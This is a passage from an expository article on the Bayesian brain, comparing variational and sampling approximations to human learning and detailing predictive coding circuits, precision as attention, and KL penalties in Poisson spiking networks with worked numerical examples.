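For size and distance, Gibbs sampling uses almost the same formula as the mean-field update. The mean-field rule sets the belief about size to a Gaussian with mean 0.8m₂ and variance 0.36, where m₂ is the mean of the belief about distance. The sampler draws a size from the same Gaussian, but with m₂ replaced by the current sampled distance, s₂. The random variation in s₂ adds the variance that the mean-field belief lacks, so the sampled sizes have the correct variance of 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 = 1. A similar relation holds for continuous causes in general. Langevin sampling moves towards more probable causes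 while adding random noise. Gershman notes in his textbook that without the noise it becomes the search for the mode that the Laplace approximation needs.

With unlimited time, sampling gives the right answer and a restricted variational method doesn't. With limited time, the comparison is less clear. A variational method quickly produces a usable belief with a predictable error, whereas the answer from a sampler that stops early depends on chance and on where it started. Kenny considers it "reasonable to assume" that the brain uses variational approximations because the problem is so large, but the size of the problem is an equally good reason to assume that it uses sampling.

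Some features of perception and judgement look more like sampling. After the crash in the garden, a Gibbs sampler would stay with "cat alone" for about 25 updates on average, then switch to "gate alone", and keep alternating. People looking at a Necker cube also alternate between two interpretations, whereas a mean-field system would settle on one and stay with it unless something else disturbed it. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) reports that a sampling model reproduces how long each interpretation of such ambiguous images typically lasts.

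Gershman's textbook describes a comparable effect in judgements of probability. When Tversky and Koehler asked people for the probability that someone dies of natural causes, the average answer was 0.58. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 0.73. A person who estimates the probability from a few remembered examples will miss some causes, and naming the typical ones adds them to the sample. Naming unusual causes, such as pneumonia, lowers the total. These distortions grow under time pressure, when people presumably draw fewer samples.

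### Order effects in human learning

The clearest behavioural evidence for a restricted belief comes from experiments on the order of learning. For an exact Bayesian who thinks the rules are fixed, order doesn't matter, because the posterior depends on the product of the likelihoods, which is the same in any order. A learner who simplifies the belief after every trial can end up with different beliefs when the same trials come in a different order.

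Suppose someone starts out believing that each of two foods, A and B, has an independent 0.5 chance of being harmful. A harmful food always causes a rash, and nothing else does. They eat both and get a rash, which rules out only the case where both foods are harmless. The other three cases are equally probable, so the probability that B is harmful rises to 2/3. Then they eat A alone and get another rash. A must be harmful, and an exact learner lowers the probability for B back to 0.5, because A explains both rashes. If they had eaten A alone first, the probability for B would have stayed at 0.5 throughout.

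A learner who keeps only a separate probability for each food stores 2/3 for each after the shared meal and forgets that the two were linked. The later rash from A then leaves B at 2/3. If the rash from A alone comes first, B ends at 0.5. Psychologists call the reduced suspicion of B "blocking", which is forward when A alone comes first and backward when it comes second. People show backward blocking, but it is weaker than forward blocking. Sanborn and Silva cite an experiment in which the difference was between 10% and 20% of the response scale.

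A second effect, highlighting, is harder for exact Bayesian models to explain. In an experiment that Kruschke reports in *Highlighting*, 72 students learned which key to press when a pair of words appeared on a screen. The two pairs had one word in common. The other word appeared only with an "early" key in one pair and only with a "late" key in the other. The first 40 of the 200 training trials used only early pairs, the next 40 used three early pairs for every late one, and the last 120 reversed that ratio, so each pair appeared equally often overall. Kruschke then tested the 64 students who had learned the pairs on new combinations of the words.

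| Words shown in the test | Chose the early key | Chose the late key |
|---|---|---|
| Shared word alone | 63.7% | 26.2% |
| The two distinctive words together | 35.2% | 57.8% |

The remaining responses went to two other keys, which belonged to a second copy of the design running alongside the first. An exact learner who assumed fixed rules would have no reason to prefer either key in either test. The students favoured what they learned first in one test and what they learned later in the other, so a general bias towards either early or recent evidence does not explain the result. The effect also persists when people must answer within 300 milliseconds, which suggests it arises during learning and not from reasoning at the test.

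Daw, Courville and Dayan (2008), in *Semi-rational models of conditioning*, applied a trial-by-trial approximation to a Kalman filter, a model in which each cue has an uncertain strength that drifts over time. According to Sanborn and Silva, treating the cues as independent after each trial produced highlighting but eliminated backward blocking, as it does with the two foods. To get both effects, Daw and colleagues had to use a belief partway between the independent one and the full posterior. However, they suggested that it might be too early to build mechanical limits into models of conditioning, and that an exact Bayesian with a richer picture of a changing environment might do as well.

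Sanborn and Silva instead divide the learner's belief between the two layers of their model. One layer determines which cues the learner attends to, and the other determines what the attended cues predict. With three cues and one outcome, this cuts the number of combinations to track from 13,824 to 539. They trained the model on seven trials of each type, with settings taken from an earlier model of Kruschke's. The exact version produced no highlighting and equal forward and backward blocking. The divided version produced highlighting, and with as many training trials as the human participants had, the effect was about as large as theirs. It also produced weaker backward blocking than forward blocking, as in people.

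This is good evidence that a belief in separate parts, simplified after each trial, can reproduce human errors, but weaker evidence for free energy minimisation, because Sanborn and Silva minimised KL(p(s|o)||q), the opposite order. The difference matters even in the example of the two foods. An independent belief that minimises F can't give any probability to both foods being innocent, so after the shared meal it must become certain that one food is guilty and leave the other at 0.5. If the guilty food is A, B ends at 0.5 whatever the order of the meals. If it is B, later evidence about A cannot clear B. Sanborn and Silva's approach predicts neither pattern. The contrast would be weaker with real causes, which are less clear-cut, and a direct test would have to fit both versions to the same data.

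Kruschke explains highlighting by attention. When the late pairs appear, learners already associate the shared word with the wrong key, so they turn to the new word and associate it strongly with the correct key. In support of this account, people look longer at highlighted cues and less at blocked ones, and those who show strong blocking tend to show strong highlighting too. Sanborn and Silva show that people's choices can be explained without rapid shifts of attention, but their model makes no prediction about where people look. Kruschke has also objected that computer science offers so many approximations that picking one hardly constrains a theory. Sanborn and Silva reply in effect that once a modeller has fixed the parts of the belief and the measure of divergence, the calculation involves no further choices.

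### Telling variational and sampling errors apart

Samplers that carry only a few hypotheses from trial to trial also produce order effects, so these effects do not show which kind of approximation people use. *How does the brain compute with probabilities?* describes another effect that seemed specific to one method but was later found with both. When people watch a stream of noisy evidence before making a decision, they sometimes give too much weight to the early evidence. Haefner and colleagues found this bias in a sampling model in 2016, and Lange and colleagues found in 2021 that a variational model predicted it too. The 2021 study also compared two related tasks and explained both with one generative model and one inference algorithm. This is a stricter test than fitting a single task, because some generative model can make almost any behaviour in one task look optimal.

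Variability is a more promising way to distinguish variational inference from sampling. A variational method always reaches the same answer from the same starting belief and evidence, while a sampler's answers differ from one run to the next. Daw and Courville argue in *The pigeon as particle filter* that the smooth learning curves in conditioning textbooks come from averaging over many animals. Individual animals learn suddenly, and their predictions never stop fluctuating. Daw and Courville explain this with a learner that holds only a few sampled hypotheses, or even just one, and occasionally replaces them.

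*Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016) gives a similar account of how people work out which variables in a system cause which others. A model that holds a single hypothesis about the whole system and revises it one link at a time by Gibbs sampling fitted people's judgements better than a related sampler that proposed changes differently. In the variational alternative, people would keep a separate degree of belief about every link and reduce the inconsistencies between them. The paper treats the two approaches as ends of a range, since a learner who remembers more uncertainty about individual links is closer to the variational end.

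The variational account can accommodate some of this variability by adding random noise to responses, but then the noise explains the data, rather than the variational method. Gershman also notes that the mean-field approximation often gives nearly the same answers as exact inference, which is why engineers like it and psychologists find it hard to test. An experiment can distinguish the two only where the unknowns depend strongly on one another, as with size and distance, or the cat and the gate.

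## How neurons could minimise free energy

Whatever approximation the brain uses, neurons have to carry it out, and each neuron receives signals from only a small part of the brain. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, therefore sets two requirements for a biologically plausible model. A neuron should compute using only the activity of its input neurons and the strengths of their connections to it, and a synapse should change based only on the activity of the two neurons it joins. If the distributions are Gaussian, minimising free energy leads to predictive coding, which comes close to meeting both requirements because the slope of F then consists of prediction errors that neurons could compute locally.

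### One cause and two prediction errors

Suppose the listener now knows there is a cat in the garden and wants to judge how far away it is. On past nights cats have been 3 metres away on average, with a variance of 1. Tonight's sound suggests 5 metres, and readings of this kind have a variance of 0.25. Precision is the inverse of variance, so the prior has a precision of 1 and the observation a precision of 4.

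The negative logarithm of a Gaussian density is half the squared distance from the mean, multiplied by the precision, plus a constant. If the belief is a Gaussian with mean m, the free energy is therefore

F = ½wₒ(o − m)² + ½wₚ(m − μ)² + terms that do not depend on m,

where μ is the prior mean and wₒ and wₚ are the precisions of the observation and the prior. The difference o − m is the sensory prediction error, and m − μ is the error relative to the prior. To go downhill on F, the listener repeatedly moves m a small step against the slope:

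new m = m + 0.1 × [4(5 − m) − (m − 3)].

| Step | Estimate, m | Weighted sensory error, 4(5 − m) | Weighted prior error, m − 3 | F (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 9.03 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 4.23 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.03 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.73 |
| Limit | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.63 |

The values of F are for a belief that already has its best variance, 0.2, the inverse of the total precision. Each step halves the remaining distance to 4.6, the exact posterior mean, which is the average of 5 and 3 weighted by their precisions: (4 × 5 + 1 × 3) / 5. At that point F equals the surprise.

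The prediction errors remain when inference is complete. Both weighted errors end at 1.6, and m stops moving because they cancel. A population of neurons that signals prediction errors would therefore stay active even after perfect inference. If the step size were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the estimate would jump between 3 and 6.2 forever, and with any larger step size it would overshoot by more each time.

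Bogacz shows how a small circuit could do this calculation. One node holds the estimate and two others hold the weighted errors. The prior mean and the variances are connection strengths, because they have to last, while the estimate and the errors are levels of activity, because they change with every stimulus. An error node would seem to need to divide by the variance, which is a lot to ask of a neuron, but it can get the same result by inhibiting itself. Its activity, ε, changes at the rate

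(o − m) − variance × ε,

and so comes to rest when ε = (o − m) / variance. With a discrepancy of 2 and a variance of 0.25, it settles at 8, as in the top row of the table. The full circuit reaches the same estimate as the direct calculation, but more slowly and with some oscillation, because the nodes have to wait for one another.

The scheme also works when the observation is not just a noisy copy of the cause. In Bogacz's example, an animal judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects, which grows with the square of the size. The animal expects a size of 3 and receives a light intensity of 2, and both variances are 1. The circuit multiplies the sensory error by the slope of the square, 2m, before using it to change the estimate m, which settles at about 1.6. This is much closer to √2 (about 1.4), the size suggested by the light alone, than to the expected 3, because a small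 change in size near √2 changes the light a lot. The exact posterior in this example is not Gaussian, and the circuit finds only its peak. A belief concentrated on a single point has infinite free energy, so the derivation drops the entropy term, which is the same wherever the point lies.

### Many causes and many levels

Rao and Ballard's model of the visual cortex applies the same idea to whole patches of an image. Each neuron stands for a feature, and the model predicts the image by adding up the features in proportion to the neurons' activity. Error units subtract this prediction from the image, pixel by pixel, and send the difference back through the same weights in reverse, so each neuron receives the part of the error that its feature could explain. Bogacz notes that after training on natural images, the model's features resembled the receptive fields of neurons in the primary visual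 cortex. According to a 2011 review co-written by Rao, predictive coding also explains contextual effects, in which a stimulus's surroundings change a neuron's response to it.

Vafaii and colleagues write the model, with all precisions set to 1, as a single equation:

change in m ∝ Φᵀx − ΦᵀΦm − (m − m₀).

Here x is the image, m lists the activity of the neurons, m₀ is the prior mean, and Φ is a table with one column of pixel weights for each feature. The term Φᵀx is input from the image, ΦᵀΦm is inhibition between neurons whose features overlap, and m − m₀ is a leak back towards the prior. This is the same calculation with the brackets multiplied out, but it no longer contains an error term. Similarly, the update for the cat's distance, 4(5 − m) − (m − 3), equals 23 − 5m, so a single neuron with a constant input of 23 and a leak of five times its own activity would go through the same values,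 3, 3.8, 4.2 and so on. Error neurons could therefore be missing even if every assumption behind predictive coding holds.

Friston and Parr credit Rao and Ballard with two further contributions. The first was to separate inference about the causes of an image from learning how causes produce images, and to explain both by the reduction of prediction error. The second was to show that predictive coding is equivalent to Kalman filtering, which corrects an estimate by adding the prediction error multiplied by a "gain". For the cat, the gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the estimate changes from 3 to 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6.

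A hierarchy replaces the fixed prior mean with an estimate that can itself change. Suppose the listener also has to work out how far away cats are keeping tonight, perhaps because a dog is out. This typical distance has a prior mean of 3 and a variance of 1, and tonight's cat is at the typical distance plus or minus some variation, also with a variance of 1. The sound again suggests 5 metres, with a precision of 4. Writing m₁ for the cat's distance and m₂ for the typical distance, the updates are

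change in m₁ ∝ 4(5 − m₁) − (m₁ − m₂)

change in m₂ ∝ (m₁ − m₂) − (m₂ − 3).

The error m₁ − m₂ appears in both lines with opposite signs. It lowers the estimate at the lower level and raises the one at the higher level, which brings prediction and estimate closer together until the system settles at 4.78 for this cat and 3.89 for the typical distance. These are the exact posterior means. The variances are too small, as in the example of size and distance, because the belief treats the two levels as independent. For the typical distance, the variance is 0.5 and should be 0.56.

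*A theory of cortical responses* (Friston, 2005) describes a hierarchical version that also learns the variance of each feature and how features vary together. Bogacz points out that this lets a network recognise textures. Adjacent squares on a chequerboard have opposite colours wherever the board lies on the retina, so the pattern is in the covariances and not in the average brightness of any point. Later versions also predict motion. According to Friston and Parr, generalised predictive coding represents acceleration and higher orders of change as well as the position and velocity tracked by an ordinary Kalman filter.

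### A proposed circuit in the cortex

The cortex has six layers, and connections between its areas follow a pattern that *Repetition suppression and its contextual determinants in predictive coding* (2016) summarises. Connections from lower to higher areas start mostly in the superficial layers and end in the middle layer, while connections from higher to lower areas start mostly in the deep layers and end everywhere except the middle one. In *Canonical microcircuits for predictive coding* (2012), Bastos, Usrey and colleagues matched this anatomy to the theory by assigning roles to pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. In their proposal, the superficial pyramidal cells send prediction errors up, and the deep ones hold the estimates and send predictions down. Mumford had already suggested much the same division.

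The argument for this division is mostly a deduction. *The graphical brain* (2017) reasons that the scheme needs errors to pass to higher areas, and that superficial cells are the source of the connections to those areas, so superficial cells probably carry the errors. But the same anatomy would suit any theory in which different information travels in each direction. *Reflections on agranular architecture* (2013) acknowledges that its version of the circuit comes "from anatomy alone" and leaves out most of the inhibitory cells. *Is predictive coding theory articulated enough to be testable?*, a 2015 commentary on the proposal by Bastos and colleagues, concludes that the central issue for any test is how the cortex computes error signals, which the theory does not yet specify concretely enough. *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural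 network model* (2025) still found only limited evidence for separate populations of error and prediction neurons.

Error neurons are the hardest part of the scheme to build from real cells. Kataoka and Doya (2026), in *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption*, list what the mathematics demands of them:

- They have no state of their own that carries over from one moment to the next.
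- They send graded signals that can be negative, although neurons cannot fire at a negative rate.
- Each of them has a private, one-to-one connection from the neuron it checks.
- Their upward connections have exactly the same strengths as the downward connections that carry predictions.

Modellers have partial answers. *Cortical networks with multiple interneuron types generate oscillatory patterns during predictive coding* (2025) uses one group of cells for input above the prediction and another for input below it. Kataoka and Doya object that each pair of cells would then need inputs of equal strength and opposite sign, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that a neuron usually either excites or inhibits all its targets. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, relaxed the other demands in simulated networks that classified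 images of digits and clothing. Learning the upward weights separately, with a simple local rule, made almost no difference to accuracy. Replacing the one-to-one connections with learned ones lowered accuracy slightly in some networks. Combining all the relaxations lowered it in every case, and some networks did barely better than chance.

### Precision as gain, and attention

In Bogacz's circuit, the variance is the strength with which an error node inhibits itself. If this inhibition weakens, the same discrepancy produces a larger response, so precision, the inverse of variance, acts as a gain on the error signal. Friston and Parr place this gain at the superficial pyramidal cells and suggest that different chemical messengers adjust it, with acetylcholine setting the precision of sensory signals, noradrenaline that of priors, and dopamine that of choices between actions. *Computational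 components of visual predictive coding circuitry* (Shipp, 2024) describes models in which a third class of neuron, alongside those for predictions and errors, sets the precision.

In this theory, attention is the adjustment of this gain. Attending to a sound raises the precision of its prediction errors, so the sound has more influence on the belief. If the listener raises the sensory precision from 4 to 9, the estimate of the cat's distance rises from 4.6 to 4.8 metres. If the listener is distracted and the precision drops to 1, the estimate falls to 4.0 metres.

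A higher gain makes perception more accurate if attention makes the reading more reliable, for example because the listener turns towards the sound. If the noise stays the same, the higher gain makes the listener overconfident, as too little weight on the KL penalty would. A system therefore has to estimate precision too. In the scheme Friston and Parr describe, the estimate comes from the sizes of recent squared errors, and higher areas send down predictions of precision as well as content.

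This part of the theory has attracted psychiatrists. With a sensory precision of 0.25, the listener would put the cat at 3.4 metres, close to where they expected it before hearing anything. An extreme case might resemble a hallucination, in which a person perceives what they expect with little support from the senses. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* (2026) stresses that precision in this sense is the estimated reliability of an error signal, which is different from how confident people feel about their decisions. A patient's reported confidence therefore does not measure precision.

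### Learning on the same slope

A network can learn by moving the model's parameters down the slope of F in the same way, but much more slowly. The prior mean changes in proportion to the weighted prior error. After the cat at 5 metres that error is 1.6, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the prior mean moves from 3 to 3.016. Over many nights the prior mean approaches the average of the listener's estimates. If the predicted observation is θm, where θ is the strength of a connection and m is the estimate, then θ changes in proportion to the weighted sensory error multiplied by m. This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which a synapse changes according to the product of the activity on its two sides.

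Friston and Parr map these processes onto the brain by their speed and type. Neural activity represents the current state of the world, changes in synaptic gain represent precision, and connections represent the lasting parameters. Each depends on the others, so the scheme is a mean-field approximation of the kind already described, with three groups of unknowns.

Learning the variances is more difficult. Following the slope of F moves each variance towards the average squared error, but the estimate has already adjusted to the observation, so the errors are smaller than they should be. If the world matches the listener's model exactly, the squared prior error averages 0.8 over many nights instead of 1, and the squared sensory error averages 0.05 instead of 0.25. Both are too small by 0.2, which is exactly the variance of the belief. A network that learned from these errors would shrink its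 sensory variance, follow the observations more closely, produce still smaller errors and shrink the variance again, towards zero. To add the missing 0.2 back, a system must store the variance of its belief as well as its best estimate.

Friston's 2005 model does not allow any variance to fall below 1. Bogacz explains this limit differently, noting that an error node would never settle if its variance were zero and would settle very slowly if the variance were close to zero.

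Learning how several inputs vary together poses another problem. The rule requires the inverse of a matrix, and each entry in the inverse depends on all the connections, which no single synapse can detect. Bogacz solves this by adding an inhibitory cell to each error node. The cell's activity settles at the plain error, o − m, while the node's settles at the weighted error. The connection between them can then learn from these two activities alone, growing when their product is above 1 and shrinking when it is below. In a simulation with a true variance of 2, the connection approached 2 over 1,000 trials. However, the simulation held the estimates fixed, so it did not test whether the variance would shrink when estimates adjust to the input.

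### What predictive coding assumes

Millidge describes predictive coding as a process theory, a specific account of how neurons might minimise free energy. The table shows what each of its assumptions contributes.

| Assumption | What it contributes | What follows without it |
|---|---|---|
| A hierarchical generative model | Each level predicts the level below | There may still be errors, but no chain of areas to pass them along |
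| A factorised belief | Each level can update from nearby signals | Neurons must also represent how beliefs at different levels depend on one another |
| Gaussian distributions | The slope of F is a difference between actual and predicted values | Errors take other forms. If extreme noise is common, as in a double-exponential distribution, only the direction of a discrepancy counts and not its size |
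| The Laplace approximation | F depends only on the peak of the belief | Neurons must average over the whole belief, for example by sampling |
| Gradient descent | Errors change the estimate gradually | The brain could jump straight to the answer or use a learned mapping, with no error signals |

We can check the last row with the cat example. Setting m directly to (4 × 5 + 1 × 3) / 5 gives 4.6 in one step, without any neuron computing an error.

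Friston and Parr argue that the Gaussian assumption is milder than it looks, because almost any random variation in a continuous quantity is approximately Gaussian close to its most probable value. This is a fair defence for small departures from a single peak, but not for beliefs with two peaks, like the one about the crash, or lopsided beliefs, like the one about the rate of rustles.

### Beyond Gaussian beliefs

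Kataoka and Doya relaxed the Gaussian assumption for the prior and the belief, though not for the likelihood. They allow any distribution from the exponential family, a large class that includes the Gaussian, the Bernoulli (for events that either happen or don't) and the Poisson (for counts). Every such distribution has a "natural" parameter, which can take positive or negative values, and a mean, which rises steadily with it. In their model the natural parameter is a neuron's internal state, something like its membrane potential, and the mean is its firing rate. The internal state changes according to

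change in state ∝ −state + prior input + weighted prediction error,

so the inputs simply add up, as in ordinary predictive coding. The choice of distribution determines the curve that turns the state into a firing rate. A Gaussian gives a straight line, which allows negative rates. A Bernoulli gives an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and a Poisson gives an exponential curve that never falls below zero. Different neurons in one network can have different curves, as they do in the cortex.

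This equation follows the natural gradient, which is the slope corrected for how sensitive the firing rate is to the state. With the ordinary slope, a neuron whose firing probability was already close to 0 or 1 would hardly respond when the evidence changed.

The equation is only approximate, because it leaves out a term that depends on how lopsided the belief is. This term is small for a Bernoulli neuron, but for a Poisson neuron it grows as fast as the firing rate. Kataoka and Doya tested the model with 512 Bernoulli neurons in one layer and 256 in the next, on sequences of handwritten digits that changed every 20 time steps. The free energy of the lower layer rose at most changes of digit and then fell quickly. Kataoka and Doya take this as evidence that the approximation is good enough, which is reasonable for Bernoulli neurons but leaves the harder Poisson case open.

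The scheme fails when the likelihood is not Gaussian either, because each neuron would then have to take account of the current spikes of every other neuron in its layer and the strengths of their connections. Kataoka and Doya conclude that in such cases the brain could minimise free energy only approximately, and that predictive coding would be one of several approximations.

### A spiking network

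Vafaii and colleagues started from free energy and asked what network it implies if neurons communicate by spikes. They chose Poisson distributions for the prior and the belief, a Gaussian likelihood, and the natural gradient. The result, which they call the iterative Poisson variational autoencoder, has nearly the same equation as Rao and Ballard's model:

change in u ∝ Φᵀx − ΦᵀΦz − b(u − u₀).

Here u is a neuron's membrane potential, u₀ is its value under the prior, z is the number of spikes the neuron fires, and b is the weight on the KL penalty. Neurons therefore affect one another only through whole spikes, whereas in the Gaussian model they exchange continuous values. The firing rate is the exponential of the potential, so adding 0.7 to the potential roughly doubles the rate. Subtracting inhibition from the potential divides the rate, which is how neurons with similar features suppress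 one another. This division resembles the normalisation that physiologists observe in the cortex, and the model produces it without a separate mechanism.

If the belief at each moment becomes the prior for the next, and the network takes only one step per moment, the leak term vanishes and the potential accumulates input minus inhibition. Updating the prior in this way suits a continuous stream of images better than returning to a fixed prior.

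The team trained networks of 512 neurons on small patches of natural images. After 1,000 steps of inference, the Poisson network's reconstructions captured 83% of the variation in the images, with 77% of its neurons silent at any moment. A Gaussian version captured 87%, but none of its neurons were ever silent. A Gaussian version whose negative outputs were set to zero captured 82%, with 58% silent. The Poisson network was the slowest of the three to settle, taking 95 steps compared with 69 for the plain Gaussian version.

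Only the Poisson network learned features like those of the primary visual cortex, which are small striped patches at various angles. Its responses also had a delay that depended on contrast, as those of neurons there do. The Gaussian assumption, which makes predictive coding easy to derive, seems to give a less brain-like code in this setting. But the Poisson network's advantage may come more from sparse activity than from spikes. An older sparse coding model without spikes, the locally competitive algorithm, did as well on the combined measure of reconstruction and sparsity, though its results varied more with the settings.

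Inference in the Poisson network meets Bogacz's requirement of local computation, since each neuron only adds up weighted inputs. Training does not meet his requirement for synapses, because the team adjusted the weights by tracing errors back through every step of inference. They left a biologically plausible learning rule to future work.

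## The prior and the cost of departing from it

The Poisson network learned a sparser code than the Gaussian one, partly because of the KL penalty. How much a change of belief adds to free energy depends on both the form of the prior and how far the belief moves.

### What a shift in belief costs

For one Gaussian unknown, let the prior have mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and let the belief have mean μ and variance σ². The penalty is

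KL = ½ [(μ − μ₀)² / σ₀² + r − 1 − ln r], where r = σ² / σ₀².

Moving the mean by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 nats to the divergence from the prior, and moving it by two adds 2 nats. These amounts don't depend on the value of the prior mean. The terms in r give the contribution from becoming more or less certain, which is zero if the variance stays the same. When the listener's estimate of the cat's distance moved from 3 metres to 4.6 and its variance fell from 1 to 0.2, the shift added 1.28 nats and the extra certainty added 0.40, for a total of 1.68 of the 2.63 nats of final free energy.

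A Poisson distribution has a single parameter, the average count. Suppose a neuron's baseline (prior) rate is λ₀ spikes and a stimulus multiplies it by y. For a count of z, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is z ln y − λ₀(y − 1). The average count under the belief is yλ₀, so the penalty is

KL = λ₀ (y ln y − y + 1).

| Baseline rate | Doubling the rate | Halving it | Falling silent | One extra spike on average |
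|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.1 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 0.386 | 0.153 | 1 | 0.386 |
| 10 | 3.86 | 1.53 | 10 | 0.048 |

Vafaii and Yates summarize the Poisson case as "silence is cheap" and the Gaussian case as "ignorance is cheap", because a Gaussian system can reduce the penalty for shifting its mean by widening its prior. The Poisson slogan needs some qualification, because a neuron with a high baseline incurs a large penalty for falling silent. The last column shows that a fixed number of extra spikes incurs a larger penalty from a low baseline than from a high one.

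The formula does favour lower activity overall. If a neuron halves its baseline and all its responses, every y stays the same and the Poisson penalty halves. If a Gaussian unit halves all its means and standard deviations, its penalty doesn't change. But when a Poisson neuron halves its rates, the network has to double the neuron's outgoing weights to keep the same reconstruction, and this doubles the variance that the neuron's random spiking adds to the reconstruction. The best firing rate balances this variance against the penalty.

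### Sparse priors

A code is sparse if most of its units are at zero at any moment. Vafaii and colleagues show that predictive coding and sparse coding, another classic model of the visual cortex, both follow from minimising free energy with a belief concentrated on a single value. Predictive coding uses a Gaussian prior, while sparse coding uses a more sharply peaked one, such as the Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero.

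Take one unit with an input o, a sensory precision of 1 and a prior of scale 1 centred on zero. Apart from constants, the free energy of an estimate m is ½(o − m)² + ½m² with the Gaussian prior and ½(o − m)² + |m| with the Laplace prior. The best estimates are:

| Input | Gaussian prior | Laplace prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gaussian penalty is flat at zero, so even a tiny input moves the estimate away from zero, and no unit is exactly silent. The Laplace penalty has the same slope everywhere, so inputs of 1 or less leave the estimate at zero, and larger inputs are reduced by only 1.

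The two priors also divide activity differently when features overlap. If two units could explain the same edge equally well, a Gaussian prior splits the activity between them, because the penalty is 1 nat for two units at 1 and 2 nats for one unit at 2. The Laplace penalty is 2 nats either way, so a slightly better fit is enough to give all the activity to one unit. This suits a world in which an edge is either there or not. The Poisson penalty favours sharing. For two neurons with a baseline of 1 spike, it is zero if both stay at 1 and 1.386 nats if one doubles and the other falls silent. Vafaii and Yates compare it to the penalty in sparse coding, but because it is proportional to the baseline rate. Its strength also varies with how far the response departs from the baseline, whereas the sparse coding penalty has a fixed strength.

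### Do nats cost energy?

In the Poisson formula, λ₀ is a number of spikes, and spikes use energy in both the neuron and its targets. Vafaii and Yates argue that the KL penalty is therefore a metabolic cost as well as an informational one. The derivation itself does not involve energy, and the metabolic cost enters when the modeller describes neurons by spike counts.

To test this, they trained variational autoencoders on 16×16-pixel patches of natural images. The effect might arise only because Poisson counts can't be negative, so they compared the Poisson network with a "rectified" Gaussian one, which sets negative samples to zero before decoding them. They varied the number of hidden units from 64 to 2,048 and the weight on the KL penalty from 0.01 to 8.

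| As the weight on the penalty rises | Poisson | Rectified Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity | Falls nearly a hundredfold | Stays flat |
| Share of units at zero | Rises towards 100% | Levels off at about 50% |
| Combined score for reconstruction and sparsity | Best at a weight of 1 | Worsens steadily |

Rectification alone produces a share of 50% when a Gaussian is centred on zero. At equal sparsity the two networks reconstructed images about equally well, so the Poisson network's advantage was control over the trade-off, not better accuracy. Its best weight was 1, which corresponds to ordinary free energy.

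The control rules out non-negative outputs as the whole explanation. It does not test every non-negative distribution, and its penalty applies to the Gaussian values before rectification, so a flat response was to be expected. Vafaii and Yates attribute the Poisson result to the link between mean and variance, but that link is not sufficient. An exponential distribution's variance also rises with its mean, yet its KL penalty depends only on the ratio of the two means, so scaling both down does not reduce it. The Poisson penalty's dependence on absolute scale seems to come from counting, since one spike is a fixed unit. Vafaii and Yates suggest this themselves, noting that the negative binomial, a count distribution that fits the extra variability of cortical neurons, also has a penalty proportional to the baseline rate.

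The inference from spikes to energy is weaker. The experiment did not measure energy use directly, and its "metabolic cost" is the average activity of the hidden units. The formula also leaves out the energy a neuron uses when it isn't firing. A real brain might save energy for reasons unrelated to free energy, and the experiment with image patches can't rule this out.

### Regulariser, information gain or code length

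Machine learning engineers often call the KL penalty a regulariser, a term with a tunable weight that keeps a network's beliefs from moving too far from the prior. Vafaii and Yates think it is more fundamental than that, and cite a theorem that Arthur Hobson proved in 1969. Hobson asked how to measure the information in a message that changes someone's probabilities from P to Q. He required, among other things, that the measure not depend on how the unknowns are labelled, that it add up over independent sources, and that it give the same total when the message arrives in stages. Only KL(Q||P) meets the requirements, up to a choice of units.

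An example illustrates the rule about stages. Suppose a listener gives wind in the garden a probability of 0.8, a cat 0.1 and a hedgehog 0.1, and a sound changes these to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old is 0.460 nats. The listener could also make this update in two stages. The first raises the probability of an animal from 0.2 to 0.6, a divergence of 0.382 nats. The second raises the probability that the animal, if there is one, is a cat from 0.5 to 0.75, a divergence of 0.131 nats. The second divergence is weighted by 0.6, the new probability of an animal, so the total is 0.382 + 0.6 × 0.131, which is again 0.460 nats.

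Hobson's theorem justifies KL divergence as the measure of information gain. It doesn't show that a brain should be penalized for gaining information, or that one nat of information gain should count as much as one nat of reconstruction error. Interpreting the penalty as a code length helps explain the weight. In Hinton and Zemel's message-sending problem, the penalty is the net length of the part of the message that names the cause. Rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect compression, sets a limit on that length and finds the smallest possible error within it. The weight on the KL penalty then determines how much reduction in error justifies one more nat of length.

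On this view, the listener who counts a rustle as half an observation isn't necessarily irrational and may just have a small budget. Unlike the regulariser reading, this one has a testable consequence, since if the budget is real, the weight should change when time or energy runs short.

### Changed beliefs and improbable events

When q is the exact posterior, the KL penalty is called Bayesian surprise, and F equals the ordinary surprise. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* uses the resulting identity:

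−ln p(o) = Bayesian surprise + average inaccuracy.

For the rustle, the 1.61 nats of surprise divide into 0.38 of changed belief and 1.23 of remaining inaccuracy. For a strange hoot that has a probability of 0.01 whether there is a cat or only the wind, the surprise is 4.61 nats but the Bayesian surprise is zero, because the hoot favours neither cause. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* describes the well-known case of a television showing static. Each exact pattern of dots is extremely improbable, but once the viewer knows that the signal has gone, another pattern does not change the viewer's beliefs.

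Itti and Baldi's *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* also derives this measure from axioms, and proposes that it guides where people look. Itti and Baldi (2009) computed a low-level version of it for video, using simulated early visual neurons, and found that 72% of gaze shifts went to places with above-average Bayesian surprise. The figure was 84% for places that all the observers looked at. The result fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations, because sudden movement tends to score high on such a measure and might attract the eye for other reasons.

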